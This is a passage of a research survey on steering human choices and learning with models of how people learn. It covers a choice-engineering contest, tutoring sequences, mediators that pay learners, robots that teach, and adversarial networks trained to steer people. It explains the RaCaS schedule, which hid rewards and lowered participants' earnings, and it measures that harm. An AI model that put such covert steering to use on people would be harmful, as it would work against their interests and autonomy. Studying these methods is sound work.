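A schedule designed with CATIE won the static track. It steered people significantly further than schedules based on Q-learning or intuition, according to Technion UK (2025), which supports the Israeli university of Ori Plonsky, one of the researchers. The winning schedule drew about 65% of choices to the target, judging by figures in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, where Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) compare it with their own dynamic entries.

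CATIE may have beaten intuitive schedules in general, but its lead over the best one was small. *Behind RaCaS*, an article by a member of the same team, reports that the team's best static schedule reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. The team had designed this schedule by intuition, clustering the target's rewards early and hiding or delaying the others.

CATIE's win over Q-learning is more informative about how people learn. In the 2019 simulation, the schedule designed for CATIE did worst of the three static schedules because the simulated person was a Q-learner. If real people learned the same way, the Q-learning schedule should have won the competition easily. Real people evidently differ from that Q-learner in ways that affect how well a schedule steers them.

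CATIE may have won only because it was less wrong than its rivals about this one task, so the result does not show that people follow CATIE. The result also depends on the parameter values each designer chose and on how well they searched the possible schedules, so a good model could lose because its designer searched poorly. The organisers made it easier to choose parameter values by giving every entrant data from 400 people who had already played various static schedules.

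*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), which presents the organisers' results, proposes steering as an alternative way to compare models. Researchers normally compare models by how well they account for choices people have already made. Dan and Loewenstein point out that researchers then have to decide how much to penalise a complicated model for its flexibility, and that they usually test models under a narrow range of conditions. A steering contest needs no such penalty, because a complicated model that has merely fitted noise will produce a poor schedule. It is also a harder test, because a model that predicts ordinary play well can still be a bad guide to planning.

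### RaCaS and the attraction of patterns

The most successful entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), did not use a fitted learner model. *Behind RaCaS* recounts that Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem kept hearing remarks such as "I think I've figured out the logic" while they were trying out static schedules on colleagues. People seemed to enjoy understanding the pattern, perhaps more than they enjoyed the rewards. The two designers built RaCaS, their program for the dynamic track, around this idea.

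The carrot is a pattern of rewards on the target. In the first 11 trials, every second choice of the target is rewarded. This changes to every third choice until trial 25, every fourth until trial 40 and every fifth until trial 60, then back to every fourth until trial 80 and every third until the end. People therefore keep having a new pattern to discover, each only slightly different from the last.

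The penalty for trying the other option is that the pattern of regular rewards stops, and it resumes only when the person has gone back to choosing the target consistently. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw the person back.

RaCaS also has to place 25 rewards on the other option, preferably where the person won't find them. Suppose the target gives a reward every fourth time it is chosen, and the person has just chosen it three times without one. Anyone who has noticed the pattern will choose the target next, so the program puts a reward on both options. The person collects the target's reward and never sees the other. The program leaves any rewards it can't hide this way until the last trials.

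Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two nearly identical versions. Participants chose the target 70.4% of the time under one and 69.2% under the other, with an average of 69.8% across all 262 participants. Both versions beat every other entry in either track. Their leads over the best static schedule had 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points.

### Why the two teams drew different conclusions

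The organisers conclude that choice engineering, which relies on quantitative models, was the most successful way to shape behaviour in their task. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that decision-making models based only on reward may be incomplete, because people also value regularity. Each team can cite a winning entry, since CATIE's schedule was the best in the static track and RaCaS did best overall.

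The scores from the two tracks are not directly comparable, and Dan and Loewenstein had planned from the start to judge them separately. A dynamic program can respond to each person, and can wait until someone is committed to the target before hiding a reward. In the 2019 simulation, this advantage alone added six points to the score of a designer with the correct model. RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about five points. It also scored about six points higher than its designers' own static schedule, but the two were based on different psychological ideas.

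So RaCaS's lead does not show that intuition steers people better than a model does. A fairer comparison would test both RaCaS and a dynamic program designed with CATIE on real people.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from a liking for patterns. RaCaS participants got about three quarters of their rewards from the target. Given how often they chose each option, choosing the target produced a reward roughly 27% of the time and choosing the other option roughly 21%. Someone who cared only about reward would therefore also have come to prefer the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle, in which people who rarely try the other option find few of its rewards and so have even less reason to try it.

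Apart from any enjoyment, the pattern may also help by making people's next choice easier to predict, which lets the program place the other option's rewards on trials where people are unlikely to choose it. A learner who tracks contingent averages, as CATIE's does, could also follow the pattern simply because it predicts when the target will give a reward. The result therefore challenges simple Q-learning more than it challenges CATIE.

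Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a sense of control, or from a dislike of risk and ambiguity. They suggest varying how regular the rewards are. A program that hid the other option's rewards just as well, but spaced the target's rewards irregularly, would show how much the regular pattern contributes.

### What the bias cost participants

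People who played against RaCaS collected about 25.4 rewards on average, which is not significantly different from the 25 that random choices would earn on average. People who played against the other schedules averaged at least 28.6. The difference, worth three cents or more, is small, but the organisers assigned people to schedules at random, so it is good evidence that RaCaS lowered earnings.

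Choosing the target every time would also have earned exactly 25, so the bias did not push people below chance, but it made them miss extra rewards they could have found by staying flexible. This was especially true in the last trials, when many of the other option's rewards remained. RaCaS participants who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time collected 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest. This second comparison is weaker evidence of harm, because the people who kept exploring may have been more attentive to begin with.

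Unlike the drivers in the earlier experiments, the participants did not learn to resist, and their preference for the target grew through most of the session. But they never saw how many rewards they had missed, whereas a driver could easily tell that a car was in the way. They also played only one session, so the competition can't show whether RaCaS would still work on someone who had already encountered it several times.

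Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point out that RaCaS may also work less well outside the laboratory. They cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes to how choices are presented. After correction for unpublished studies, the average effect of nudges was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS.

### Lesson plans that depend on a model of the pupil

The competition's designers had no stake in what participants earned. A tutoring program, by contrast, uses its learner model for the pupil's benefit, and a wrong model may waste the pupil's time. Since the 1960s, researchers have run about forty experiments comparing lesson sequences planned with a learner model to simpler ones. In about half of them, a planned sequence beat every alternative, though many of the alternatives were weak, such as presenting the exercises in random order.

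Planned sequences have done best where psychologists already had a good model of the learning involved. With flashcards, such as those for foreign vocabulary, they did better than the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments. Success with flashcards depends on bringing each word back at the right time, which depends on how people forget. One early model assumed that a pupil who had learned a word would never forget it. Two experiments that tested sequences planned with this model found no significant benefit, while programs whose models included forgetting generally did better.

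Planning has been least successful when one topic depends on another, as in school mathematics. No experiment with such topics has found a planned sequence that beat all the alternatives. One experiment used a program that taught fractions to American fourth and fifth graders. Its designers collected data from more than 1,000 pupils and planned each pupil's next activity, out of 155, using models of how pupils learn. This adaptive plan had beaten simpler sequences in simulation, and they expected it to do so again with real pupils. But when they tried five sequences with more than 300 pupils, they found no significant differences in test scores.

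The simulation had left out how long the activities take and assumed that every pupil would complete 40. In class, pupils given one simple sequence completed about 48, partly because it used only a quick type of exercise. Pupils given the other sequences averaged 28 or fewer. The extra practice may have made up for the simple sequence's lack of variety.

### Testing a plan on several kinds of simulated pupil

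If designers test a plan on the same model they used to create it, the plan will tend to look better than it is. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes a way to check for this. The designer fits several different models of pupils to the existing data and simulates every lesson plan with each of them. The results form a table with one row per plan and one column per model. Here is a small example with invented test scores:

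| Lesson plan | Pupils follow model A | Pupils follow model B | Pupils follow model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive plan, designed with model A | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Fixed order | 9 | 9 | 8 |

A designer who used only model A would expect the adaptive plan to raise scores by two points. Under the other two models, it lowers scores by one point, so the designer should not adopt it without strong evidence for model A. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* applies the method to the fractions tutor, where it could have shown in advance that the adaptive plan might not help. It also applies the method to a concept-learning task, where it could have identified a plan that was likely to work.

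The tutor's designers then used the matrix to choose a plan for another experiment, which compared it with the simple sequence from the first. The new plan gave pupils the quickest exercises first and skipped an exercise if the pupil had probably already mastered all of its skills. The designers' models predicted that the new plan would raise scores by 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

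This time 220 pupils took part. Those with the new plan scored 7.97 on average, and those with the simple sequence scored 8.12. Pupils with the new plan improved slightly more from the pre-test (1.55 points against 1.32), but this difference was not significant.

The designers found two likely reasons for the failure. The first was that the new pupils differed from those in the earlier data. When the designers later repeated the simulations for pupils from one school district, the predicted advantage was much smaller. The second reason, which may have mattered more, was again the time that exercises took. All of the models used exercise times from the earlier data, in which pupils had usually reached the quick exercises after practising on many others. Pupils took much longer over these exercises when the new plan put them first. The models differed in how they represented learning, but all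 of them treated an exercise as taking the same time wherever it came in the sequence, so comparing their predictions could not reveal the mistake.

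## Keeping several learner models and choosing among them

The fractions tutor's designers compared several models of pupils before their second experiment, but then used one fixed lesson plan. An agent can instead keep several learner models during the interaction and revise its confidence in each as the person reacts.

The designer starts by listing candidate update rules, which may belong to different families or differ only in a parameter. Each candidate must assign a probability to every possible reaction by the person to every possible action by the agent. The agent gives each candidate $f$ a probability $b_t(f)$ and revises it by Bayes' rule after every reaction.

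The agent then plans with these probabilities as part of the state, so $(x_t, \theta_t)$ becomes $(x_t, \theta_t, b_t)$. Its plans can now account for both how an action changes the person and how much more the agent will know about the person at the next decision. The two-layer driving planner of Sagheb and colleagues does this with its belief about the driver's response rule.

### What a look after the first round is worth

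Take the earlier agent that pays 1 per round to demonstrate a new routine and earns 10 if the person's estimate of it reaches 0.8. A fast learner, with a rate of 0.5, adopts the routine after three rounds, for a profit of 7. A slow learner, with a rate of 0.1, is not worth teaching. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the person is fast. If it commits to three rounds, it expects

$$7p - 3(1-p) = 10p - 3$$

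which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.3.

Now suppose the agent can measure the person's estimate after the first round, perhaps with a short quiz. The estimate will be 0.5 for a fast learner and 0.1 for a slow one. If it has barely moved, the agent quits and has lost 1 instead of 3:

$$7p - 1(1-p) = 8p - 1$$

The plan now pays whenever $p$ is above 0.125. The table compares four ways of using the same two candidates when $p$ is 0.4.

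| What the agent does | Resulting plan | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the two learning rates (0.26) | Six rounds | −2.0 |
| Acts on the likelier model (slow) | Nothing | 0 |
| Averages the payoffs under both models | Three rounds | 1.0 |
| Averages the payoffs and checks after round one | One round, then two more if the person is fast | 2.2 |

Averaging the learning rates does worst because it plans for a rate of 0.26, which matches neither candidate. Its six rounds are twice what the fast learner needs and far too few for the slow one. Acting on the likelier model ignores a 40% chance of earning 7. An agent that knew the right model in advance would average 2.8. Checking after round one recovers most of the benefit of knowing, but falls 0.6 short because the agent still spends the first round on slow learners.

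How much the check helps depends on what the agent can observe. If it sees only whether the person adopts the routine, the first round tells it nothing, and the threshold stays at 0.3. A vague answer is hardly better. Suppose the agent can ask one question after the first round, whether the person would use the routine, and that fast learners say yes half the time and slow learners a tenth of the time. If the agent continues only after a yes, it expects

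$$-1 + 0.5p \times 8 - 0.1(1-p) \times 2 = 4.2p - 1.2$$

and the threshold falls only to 0.286.

### Acting to tell the candidates apart

The first demonstration in this example both teaches the person and tests them. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) points out that an agent that plans with its belief as part of the state finds such actions without being told to explore. The agent predicts how each action will change its beliefs, so the expected payoff already includes the value of the information. The paper's candidate models, called types, are programs that turn the history so far into probabilities for the other agent's next action, so a type can represent an agent that learns.

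The drawback is the amount of computation. The planner has to consider every sequence of actions and reactions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of rounds it looks ahead. With five possible actions and four possible reactions in each round, there are 20 sequences for one round and 3.2 million for five.

A less demanding approach is to look for actions about which the candidate models make different predictions. Robots in two recent papers do this to work out what a person wants. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot calculates how much the person's predicted next action in each state varies across the candidate goals, and treats the states with the most variation as "critical decision points". In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), the robot prefers actions that help with only a few of the remaining goals,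 because an action that helps with nearly all of them, or with none, reveals little about which goal the person has.

The candidates in both papers are goals, not update rules. A robot can often test for a goal without changing it, but testing how someone learns usually teaches them something, so the agent can't repeat the test under the same conditions. The most informative moment may also come too late. In the demonstration example, the two candidates' predictions differ by 0.4 after the first round and by 0.6, the largest gap, after the third, when it is too late for the agent to benefit from telling them apart.

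Early actions can also have lasting effects, even if the agent soon identifies the right candidate. Albrecht and colleagues simulated 78 two-player games in which the agent had ten candidates, one of them correct. It often found the correct one within three to five rounds. Its starting probabilities could still affect its long-run payoffs, because they determined its first moves and the other player adapted to those moves. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it.

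### Paying learners to change their behaviour

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, apply the remedy to a mediator that steers a group of learners by paying them. One of their examples is a clean technology that becomes affordable only if many people buy it, so that a temporary subsidy could move everyone to a better outcome. Let $\pi_t$ be the learners' current policies (how likely each is to take each action), $r$ their ordinary rewards and $u_t$ the mediator's payments. The true update rule $f^*$ gives the next policies:

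$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f^*(\,\cdot \mid \pi_t,\, r + u_t)$$

Huang and colleagues call such learners Markovian, because their next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards. They justify this assumption by citing evidence that people rely heavily on recent experience. A driver who counts how often a car has cut in would not be Markovian unless the designer added the count to the state.

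The mediator gets one attempt of $T$ steps and can't reset the learners if it goes badly. Beforehand, though, it can simulate every candidate in a finite list $\mathcal{F}$ as often as it likes. If candidate $f$ is true, a steering strategy $\psi$ is worth

$$J_f(\psi) = \beta\, G_f(\psi) - C_f(\psi)$$

Here $G_f$ is the expected goal score, which rates the learners' behaviour after the last step, and $C_f$ is the total the mediator expects to pay. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reaching the goal matters compared with saving money. The mediator looks for the strategy with the highest average $J_f$ across the list. The steering gap is the difference between the best possible goal score and the one the mediator achieves. The strategy may use the whole history of policies and payments, so it can respond differently to fast and slow learners without further training once it is in use.

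An average could hide a disaster under one candidate. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\beta$ prevents this. Suppose some strategy can keep the gap below $\epsilon/|\mathcal{F}|$ under every candidate. If

$$\beta \ge \frac{U_{\max} N H T\, |\mathcal{F}|}{\epsilon'}$$

then the best strategy keeps the gap below $\epsilon + \epsilon'$ under every candidate. In this condition, $U_{\max}$ is the largest payment allowed, $N$ the number of learners and $H$ the number of moves in each game. The proof works because gaps are never negative. If the average gap over two candidates is at most 0.005, neither gap can be above 0.01. The best strategy is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy lowers the gap or the cost under one candidate without raising either of them under some candidate.

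When the list of candidate learner models is short, the mediator can use a strategy that depends on its belief $b_t$ about which model is correct. In training, the program picks a candidate at random and simulates learners who follow it, but the strategy receives only the learners' policies and $b_t$ as input. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the strategy after each simulation. The mediator then uses the finished strategy on the real learners.

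### Two learning speeds in a stag hunt

Huang and colleagues tested the belief-based method on a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. When the other player hunts with probability $q$, hunting earns an average of $5q$ and gathering earns $4q + 2(1-q)$, so hunting is better only if $q$ is above 2/3. Learners who start out expecting the other player to hunt with a lower probability than that drift towards gathering unless someone pays them to hunt.

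The simulated learners' rate varied randomly from step to step, with an average of either 0.7 or 1.0. The mediator had 500 steps and did not know which average applied. Huang and colleagues compared three strategies from 25 starting points and counted a run as a success if the steering gap was at most 0.01.

| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
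|---|---|---|---|---|
| For slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| For fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Belief-based | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Overestimating the learning rate cuts the success rate from 99% to 13%, while underestimating it raises the cost by 46%. Devidze and colleagues found the same asymmetry when a teacher had to prepare a lesson in advance. The drop in success is steep partly because Huang and colleagues used the smallest $\beta$ that reached the target for each learning speed, which left the strategy for fast learners little margin for error. Success is also all or nothing, so some of the failures may have come close to the target.

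The belief-based strategy is not the best choice for every mediator. If both kinds of learner are equally common, it succeeds 93% of the time at an average cost of 8.3. The strategy for slow learners keeps no belief and succeeds 99.5% of the time at an average cost of 9.4. A mediator whose main goal is to reach the target would choose the strategy for slow learners despite its 13% higher cost, as would a worst-case planner.

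Uncertainty about which learner model is correct probably does not explain the belief-based strategy's failures with slow learners. The two average learning rates are one standard deviation apart. If the mediator can work out the rate from each change in policy, every step shifts the log odds toward the correct model by 0.5 on average, and ten steps typically give odds of about 150 to 1. With 490 steps left, a perfectly trained strategy should do nearly as well as one given the correct model from the start.

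This mediator also sees the learners' exact probabilities of hunting, which someone steering people would not. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the game on a grid, where the learners were neural networks and the mediator saw only their recent moves. It still steered them to the better outcome, but it knew their learning rule in that test.

### Ten players and 59,049 candidates

When the list of candidate learner models is long, the belief has too many components for this method, so Huang and colleagues divide the task into two phases. In the first, the mediator uses a strategy trained to make the candidates distinguishable. It then picks the candidate that gives the observed history the highest probability, and for the remaining steps acts as if that candidate were true.

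This can work only if the candidates are identifiable. Huang and colleagues call a list identifiable within $\tilde T$ steps, with error probability $\delta$, if some strategy satisfies

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} P_{\psi, f}\big(\hat f_{\tilde T} = f\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\hat f_{\tilde T}$ is the candidate that best fits the first $\tilde T$ steps. Whichever candidate is true, the mediator must have a high chance of picking it. If it can also steer the learners close enough to the target in the remaining steps, from wherever the first phase has left them, then a strategy with a small steering gap exists.

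One sufficient condition is that the mediator can always find a payment under which every two candidates make clearly different predictions about the next step. If the difference (the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical predictions) is at least $\zeta$, the number of steps needed grows no faster than

$$\frac{1}{\zeta} \log \frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

At a 1% error rate, going from two candidates to 59,049 only triples this figure if $\zeta$ stays the same. But a longer list tends to contain candidates that are more alike, which makes $\zeta$ smaller. The demonstration example fails the condition if the agent sees only whether the person adopts.

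The test case has ten players, and the mediator benefits only when all ten choose action A. Each player initially chooses A a third of the time. Some players are "avaricious", meaning they learn more slowly when the mediator pays them more than a certain threshold. They take longer to reach the target and so may collect more money. Each player has one of two thresholds or none, which gives $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations.

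Small payments can't reveal who is avaricious, because below the threshold everyone learns at the same speed. The trained exploration strategy identified the players almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. Huang and colleagues then gave both methods 30 steps to explore before steering. The mediator did about as well with trained exploration as one that knew the players' thresholds from the start, but ended much further from the target with random exploration.

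This task is easier than the number of candidates suggests, because the mediator observes a sample of each player's learning rate at every step and so faces ten separate choices among three options. Nobody can observe a real person's learning rate this directly.

### Fitting a rule without a list

The random-exploration method is Huang and colleagues' adaptation of work by Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, who do without a list of candidates. Their planner makes small random payments, records how the players' strategies $x$ change in response to the payments $\omega$, and fits a polynomial $p$ to a handful of these observations:

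$$\min_{p} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| p(x(t_k), \omega(t_k)) - \dot{x}(t_k) \big\|^2$$

Because many polynomials would fit so few observations, Canyakmaz and colleagues add two constraints. Each player's probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and players must tend to move towards actions that currently have higher payoffs. The planner then calculates a sequence of payments, makes the first one, checks how the players respond and recalculates.

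In another version of the stag hunt, four observations were enough to bring the players' final probability of hunting within about 0.0002 of the target, on average over 100 starting points. Two established fitting methods missed the target by 0.66 and 0.78, and their payments cost more than twenty times as much.

This method still depends on which rules the designer allows. The stag hunt players followed a polynomial rule, so the planner could recover it almost exactly. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, the players followed a ratio of polynomials, and the average final error was about 0.1. That game is also harder to steer, so the planner's inability to represent the rule exactly may not explain the whole difference. Canyakmaz and colleagues prove that polynomials can approximate, as closely as desired, any smooth rule that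 meets the constraints, but they do not prove that a few observations are enough to find the right polynomial. A person who resented being paid and moved away from the rewarded action would violate the second constraint, so no polynomial that satisfied it could represent their behavior.

### When the true rule is not on the list

Huang and colleagues' guarantees depend on realizability, so they hold for every candidate rule on the list but not for any rule outside it. Guan and colleagues found that their simulated medical assistant tolerated moderate errors in its model of the doctor, but they leave formal guarantees of that robustness to future work.

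A list of candidate models can still be good enough if it omits the person's true learning rule. Suppose the person in the demonstration example learns at a rate of 0.4, while the agent considers only 0.5 and 0.1. After the first round the person's estimate is 0.4, much closer to the fast candidate's prediction, so the agent continues. After the third round the estimate is 0.784, just below the level needed for adoption. Both candidates now correctly predict that one more round will be enough, and the agent makes a profit of 6, the most possible from this person.

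Now suppose the person responds only to novelty. The first demonstration raises the estimate to 0.5, and later ones don't change it. Starting from 0.5, the fast candidate predicts adoption after two more rounds and the slow one after nine. The agent loses 1 per round, so under either candidate it expects to lose less than the prize of 10, and it continues for another round. The estimate is still 0.5 afterwards, so the agent makes the same choice again and keeps losing 1 per round for as long as it runs.

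Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap the agent permanently in a set of situations where it always expects its actions to complete the task, and where other actions really could. In their example, an agent has to choose the same side as a partner who alternates left, right, left, right. One list contains a partner who always goes right and a partner who repeats left, right, right. Each prediction is wrong about half the time, but both are correct in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then at the latest. Another list contains only a partner who alternates in the opposite order, so the agent chooses the wrong side every time and always expects to succeed.

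They also work out when a wrong list does no damage. If the list is not critical, and the agent only ever chooses actions that a fully informed agent might also have chosen, then it is as likely as the fully informed agent to complete the task eventually. A stricter condition, probabilistic bisimulation, requires the probabilities of the two agents' progress to match at every step, which makes them equally likely to finish within any given time. Software can check this condition only against a specified true behaviour, so a designer could use the check with simulated people but not with a stranger.

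Albrecht and colleagues suggest escaping traps by adding a candidate that learns the other agent's behaviour from observation. If this candidate is certain to become accurate, it will eventually have most of the probability. For the person who responds only to novelty, even a simple record of how much each demonstration achieved would show that the later ones had no effect.

A different problem arises when a person switches between rules, following rule A on some days and rule B on others. Suppose each rule sometimes calls for an action that the other forbids. The usual update multiplies each candidate's predicted probabilities over time, so after a few days both candidates have a probability of zero. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the predicted probabilities instead. This allows for switching, but it can misjudge someone who never switches. Suppose a person always takes the same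 action, and one candidate predicts it with probability 1 while the other predicts it with probability 0.5. The sums grow by those amounts each round, so the correct candidate never gets a probability above two thirds.

There is little evidence from people. Huang and colleagues and Canyakmaz and colleagues steered only simulated learners. In an earlier experiment by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, people played simple games against a planner that considered several candidate types and allowed for people switching between them. In driving, the planner of Mun and colleagues kept its influence over a simulated driver who could turn aggressive abruptly, even though the planner's model allowed only for gradual change. The planner also worked with real drivers, but the cars it was compared with used the same driver model, so the experiment can't show how much the belief helped.

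### Rejecting a model outright

A belief only ranks the candidates, so it can't reveal that all of them are wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, add a test that can reject a model without needing a better one. For each past moment, the agent draws an action from the model's prediction, which produces an imaginary history. It then gives the real and imaginary histories a score, such as how probable each action was compared with the likeliest one at the time. Let $a$ be the real history, $\hat a$ and $\tilde a$ two imaginary ones, and $T$ the average difference between two histories' scores. The test calculates

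$$p = P\big(|T(\tilde a, \hat a)| \ge |T(a, \hat a)|\big)$$

and rejects the model if $p$ is below 0.01. If the rejections persist, the agent can try new candidates or fall back on a default plan that guarantees a minimum payoff.

Such a test needs more data than ranking the candidates does. After only 20 mornings, with 12 repeats, the desk robot was almost certain that the repeat rate was 0.5, when it was actually 0.6. A person with a repeat rate of 0.5 would produce 12 or more repeats a quarter of the time, so no test could reasonably reject that candidate yet. A test at the 1% level would need about 170 mornings to have an even chance of rejecting it.

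Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried their test on simulated agents that chose actions at random, with probabilities that changed at every step. Over 10,000 steps, the test was often close to 100% accurate, both in keeping correct models and in rejecting wrong ones. But it could not detect wrong models with a score that counted how often each action occurred, because over time all of these agents chose each action about equally often.

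The results were mixed for agents that adapted to the planner's behaviour and so were more like human learners. The test usually kept correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. It uses only reactions to the planner's own actions, so it can't detect an error about how the other agent would respond to an action the planner never takes. The desk robot's forecasts had the same limitation.

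When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the planner act at random, the test detected many more wrong models, especially when the other agents followed decision trees. It remained fairly inaccurate for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because some of these networks behaved almost identically. A planner can also rarely act at random for thousands of steps with a person. For example, a desk robot that tried one random layout each morning would need 27 years for 10,000 trials.

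## Learning the person's dynamics from data

An agent that keeps several learner models still depends on a designer to think of them. The alternative is to fit the update rule to records of people learning, usually with a neural network, which can represent rules that nobody has written down. The records contain only people's actions, so the program has to infer both what people believed at each moment and how those beliefs changed. Tian and colleagues infer both at once for people learning to control a robot.

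### From commands to beliefs

Suppose someone wants to move a robot arm 10 centimetres and believes that it moves exactly as far as they command. It actually moves half as far, so when they command 10 centimetres, it moves 5. For the remaining 5 they command 6.25, which makes sense if they now believe that the arm moves 0.8 times as far as commanded. Their estimate has gone from 1 to 0.8, two fifths of the way to the true value of 0.5. A series of commands therefore reveals a series of estimates, and a program can search for the rule that links each estimate to the next.

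Tian and colleagues represent this rule with a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Training adjusts the network's weights $w$ and the person's starting estimate $\theta_0$ to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

$$\max_{w,\,\theta_0} \sum_{\text{records}} \sum_t \log P(u^H_t \mid x_t; \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \hat f_w(\theta_0, x_{0:t+1}, u^H_{0:t})$$

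Calculating these probabilities requires predicting what a person with any given estimate would do. In general, that means solving a new planning problem for every estimate at every moment, which takes far too long. Tian and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the robot responds in proportion to commands and that the person tries to minimize a combination of the squared distance from the goal and the squared effort. The best command is then a fixed multiple of the distance from the goal, and a standard equation gives that multiple for any estimate. They also assume that the person gives this command with some random error.

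If people systematically depart from the best command, the program infers their beliefs incorrectly. Suppose the first surprise also makes the person in the example cautious, so they aim to cover only 4 of the remaining 5 centimetres. They still believe the arm covers 0.8 of each command, so they command 5 centimetres. The program assumes they are aiming for the full 5, so it infers an estimate of 1, as if they had learned nothing. Tian and colleagues warn that the network's learned parameters will compensate for such a bias, and that the robot may then influence people in unintended ways.

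Once it has the fitted rule, the robot simulates many sessions in which the network updates the person's estimate, and uses reinforcement learning to find the actions that earn the most reward. In the teaching tasks, the reward at each moment is

$$r_t = -\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 - \|u_t - u^H_t\|^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ describes how the robot really behaves, and $u_t$ is the movement it carries out, the average of the person's command and the robot's own. The robot loses reward when the person's estimate is wrong and when it departs from the person's command, so it should intervene only while intervening speeds up the person's learning.

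### Simulated learners who stop noticing

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose estimates they could check. In one task, the learner kept a lunar lander upright while learning how strongly its engine responded. In another, the learner steered a robot arm with a faulty motor that made the arm lag in one direction. Some learners adjusted their estimate a little after every movement. The threshold learners made the same adjustments except when the discrepancy was small.

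With 50 recorded sessions per task, the robot taught about as well as one that had the true update rule. Learners improved much faster with it than alone or with a robot that disturbed their commands at random. In three of the four combinations of task and learner, the robot stopped intervening once the learner's estimate was accurate enough. In the fourth, the threshold learner with the arm, the robot had to keep helping because, as the learner's estimate improved, the remaining discrepancies became too small to prompt more learning.

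In another pair of tasks, the robot got no reward for changing the person's mind. In one, the simulated person wanted to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. In the other, the person reached straight for a cup when a grasp from above was more likely to succeed. The robot knew the better choice, but its goal was only to get the task done with little interference. When it planned with the fitted rule, it intervened strongly at first, and the person adopted the better choice and needed less help afterwards. A robot that ignored the person's learning pushed too weakly to change the person's mind. It lost reward for a while because the two were working against each other, then stopped pushing and carried out the person's commands.

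### A robot arm that exaggerates its fault

In the human experiment, participants steered a real robot arm by pointing a finger in front of a webcam. They had to visit four points on a table in a diamond pattern while software pushed the arm off course in one of two directions. Twelve people practised without help, and the network learned from their commands. Ten others then used the arm with one of these faults while it taught them, and with the other on their own. Each condition had three runs of about a minute, and the order varied.

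The teaching robot began by exaggerating its fault, apparently so that people would notice and correct for it sooner. With teaching, people's commands were closer on average to the best ones for the faulty arm (F(1,19) = 12.94, p = .001). But people did not feel that they had improved more (p = .689) or understood the arm better (p = .299).

This is good evidence that teaching can help, but weaker evidence that the fitted learning rule was responsible. The experiment compared teaching with no teaching, but not with the random disturbances that Tian and colleagues had included in the simulations. A robot with no learner model that exaggerated its fault for the first few seconds might have done as well. The robot also contributed half of every movement in the teaching runs, so the results do not show how well people would have steered alone afterwards.

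The twelve people who supplied the training data had never used an arm that exaggerated its fault. In the simulations, Tian and colleagues had made the robot act at random during the recorded sessions so that the training data would show people's estimates changing in many different ways. The data from real people came from unassisted practice, so the network had to extrapolate to deliberate teaching.

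### Predicting choices without a learning rule

In a bandit task, researchers can train a network to predict a person's next choice directly, without modelling the person's estimates. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) did this in *Models that learn how humans learn* with 101 people, of whom 34 had unipolar depression and 33 had bipolar disorder. Participants pressed one of two buttons to earn snacks, in 12 blocks of 40 seconds. The better button gave a snack between 8% and 25% of the time, depending on the block, and the other gave one 5% of the time. The researchers used a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier choices and rewards from one trial to the next.

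For each of the three groups, the researchers trained the network on all but one member, used it to predict that person's choices, and repeated this for every member. The network predicted choices better than Q-learning and every other model they tried (p < .001 in each group against the best of the others).

One reason is that healthy people and people with unipolar depression were less likely to repeat a choice just after it had earned a reward. In Q-learning, a reward raises the person's estimate of the chosen button's value, which makes them more likely to repeat the choice, whatever the learning rate. The researchers also designed a more flexible version of Q-learning that could reproduce this drop in repetition. The network still predicted better, so people's choices must have contained further patterns that the other models did not include.

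### Using the network to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used three tasks to test whether such networks are also accurate enough to plan with. For each task, they trained a recurrent network on the behavior of people whom nobody was trying to steer. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network, and tested the adversary on new people.

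One task had the same rules as the dynamic track of Dan and Loewenstein's competition. The network learned from 484 people, and for comparison, Dezfouli and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 simulated Q-learners. The table shows how often each adversary's opponent chose the target.

| Adversary designed for | Opponent | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Network fitted to Q-learners | 73.8% |
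| Q-learners | Actual Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |
| People | Network fitted to people | 76.4% |
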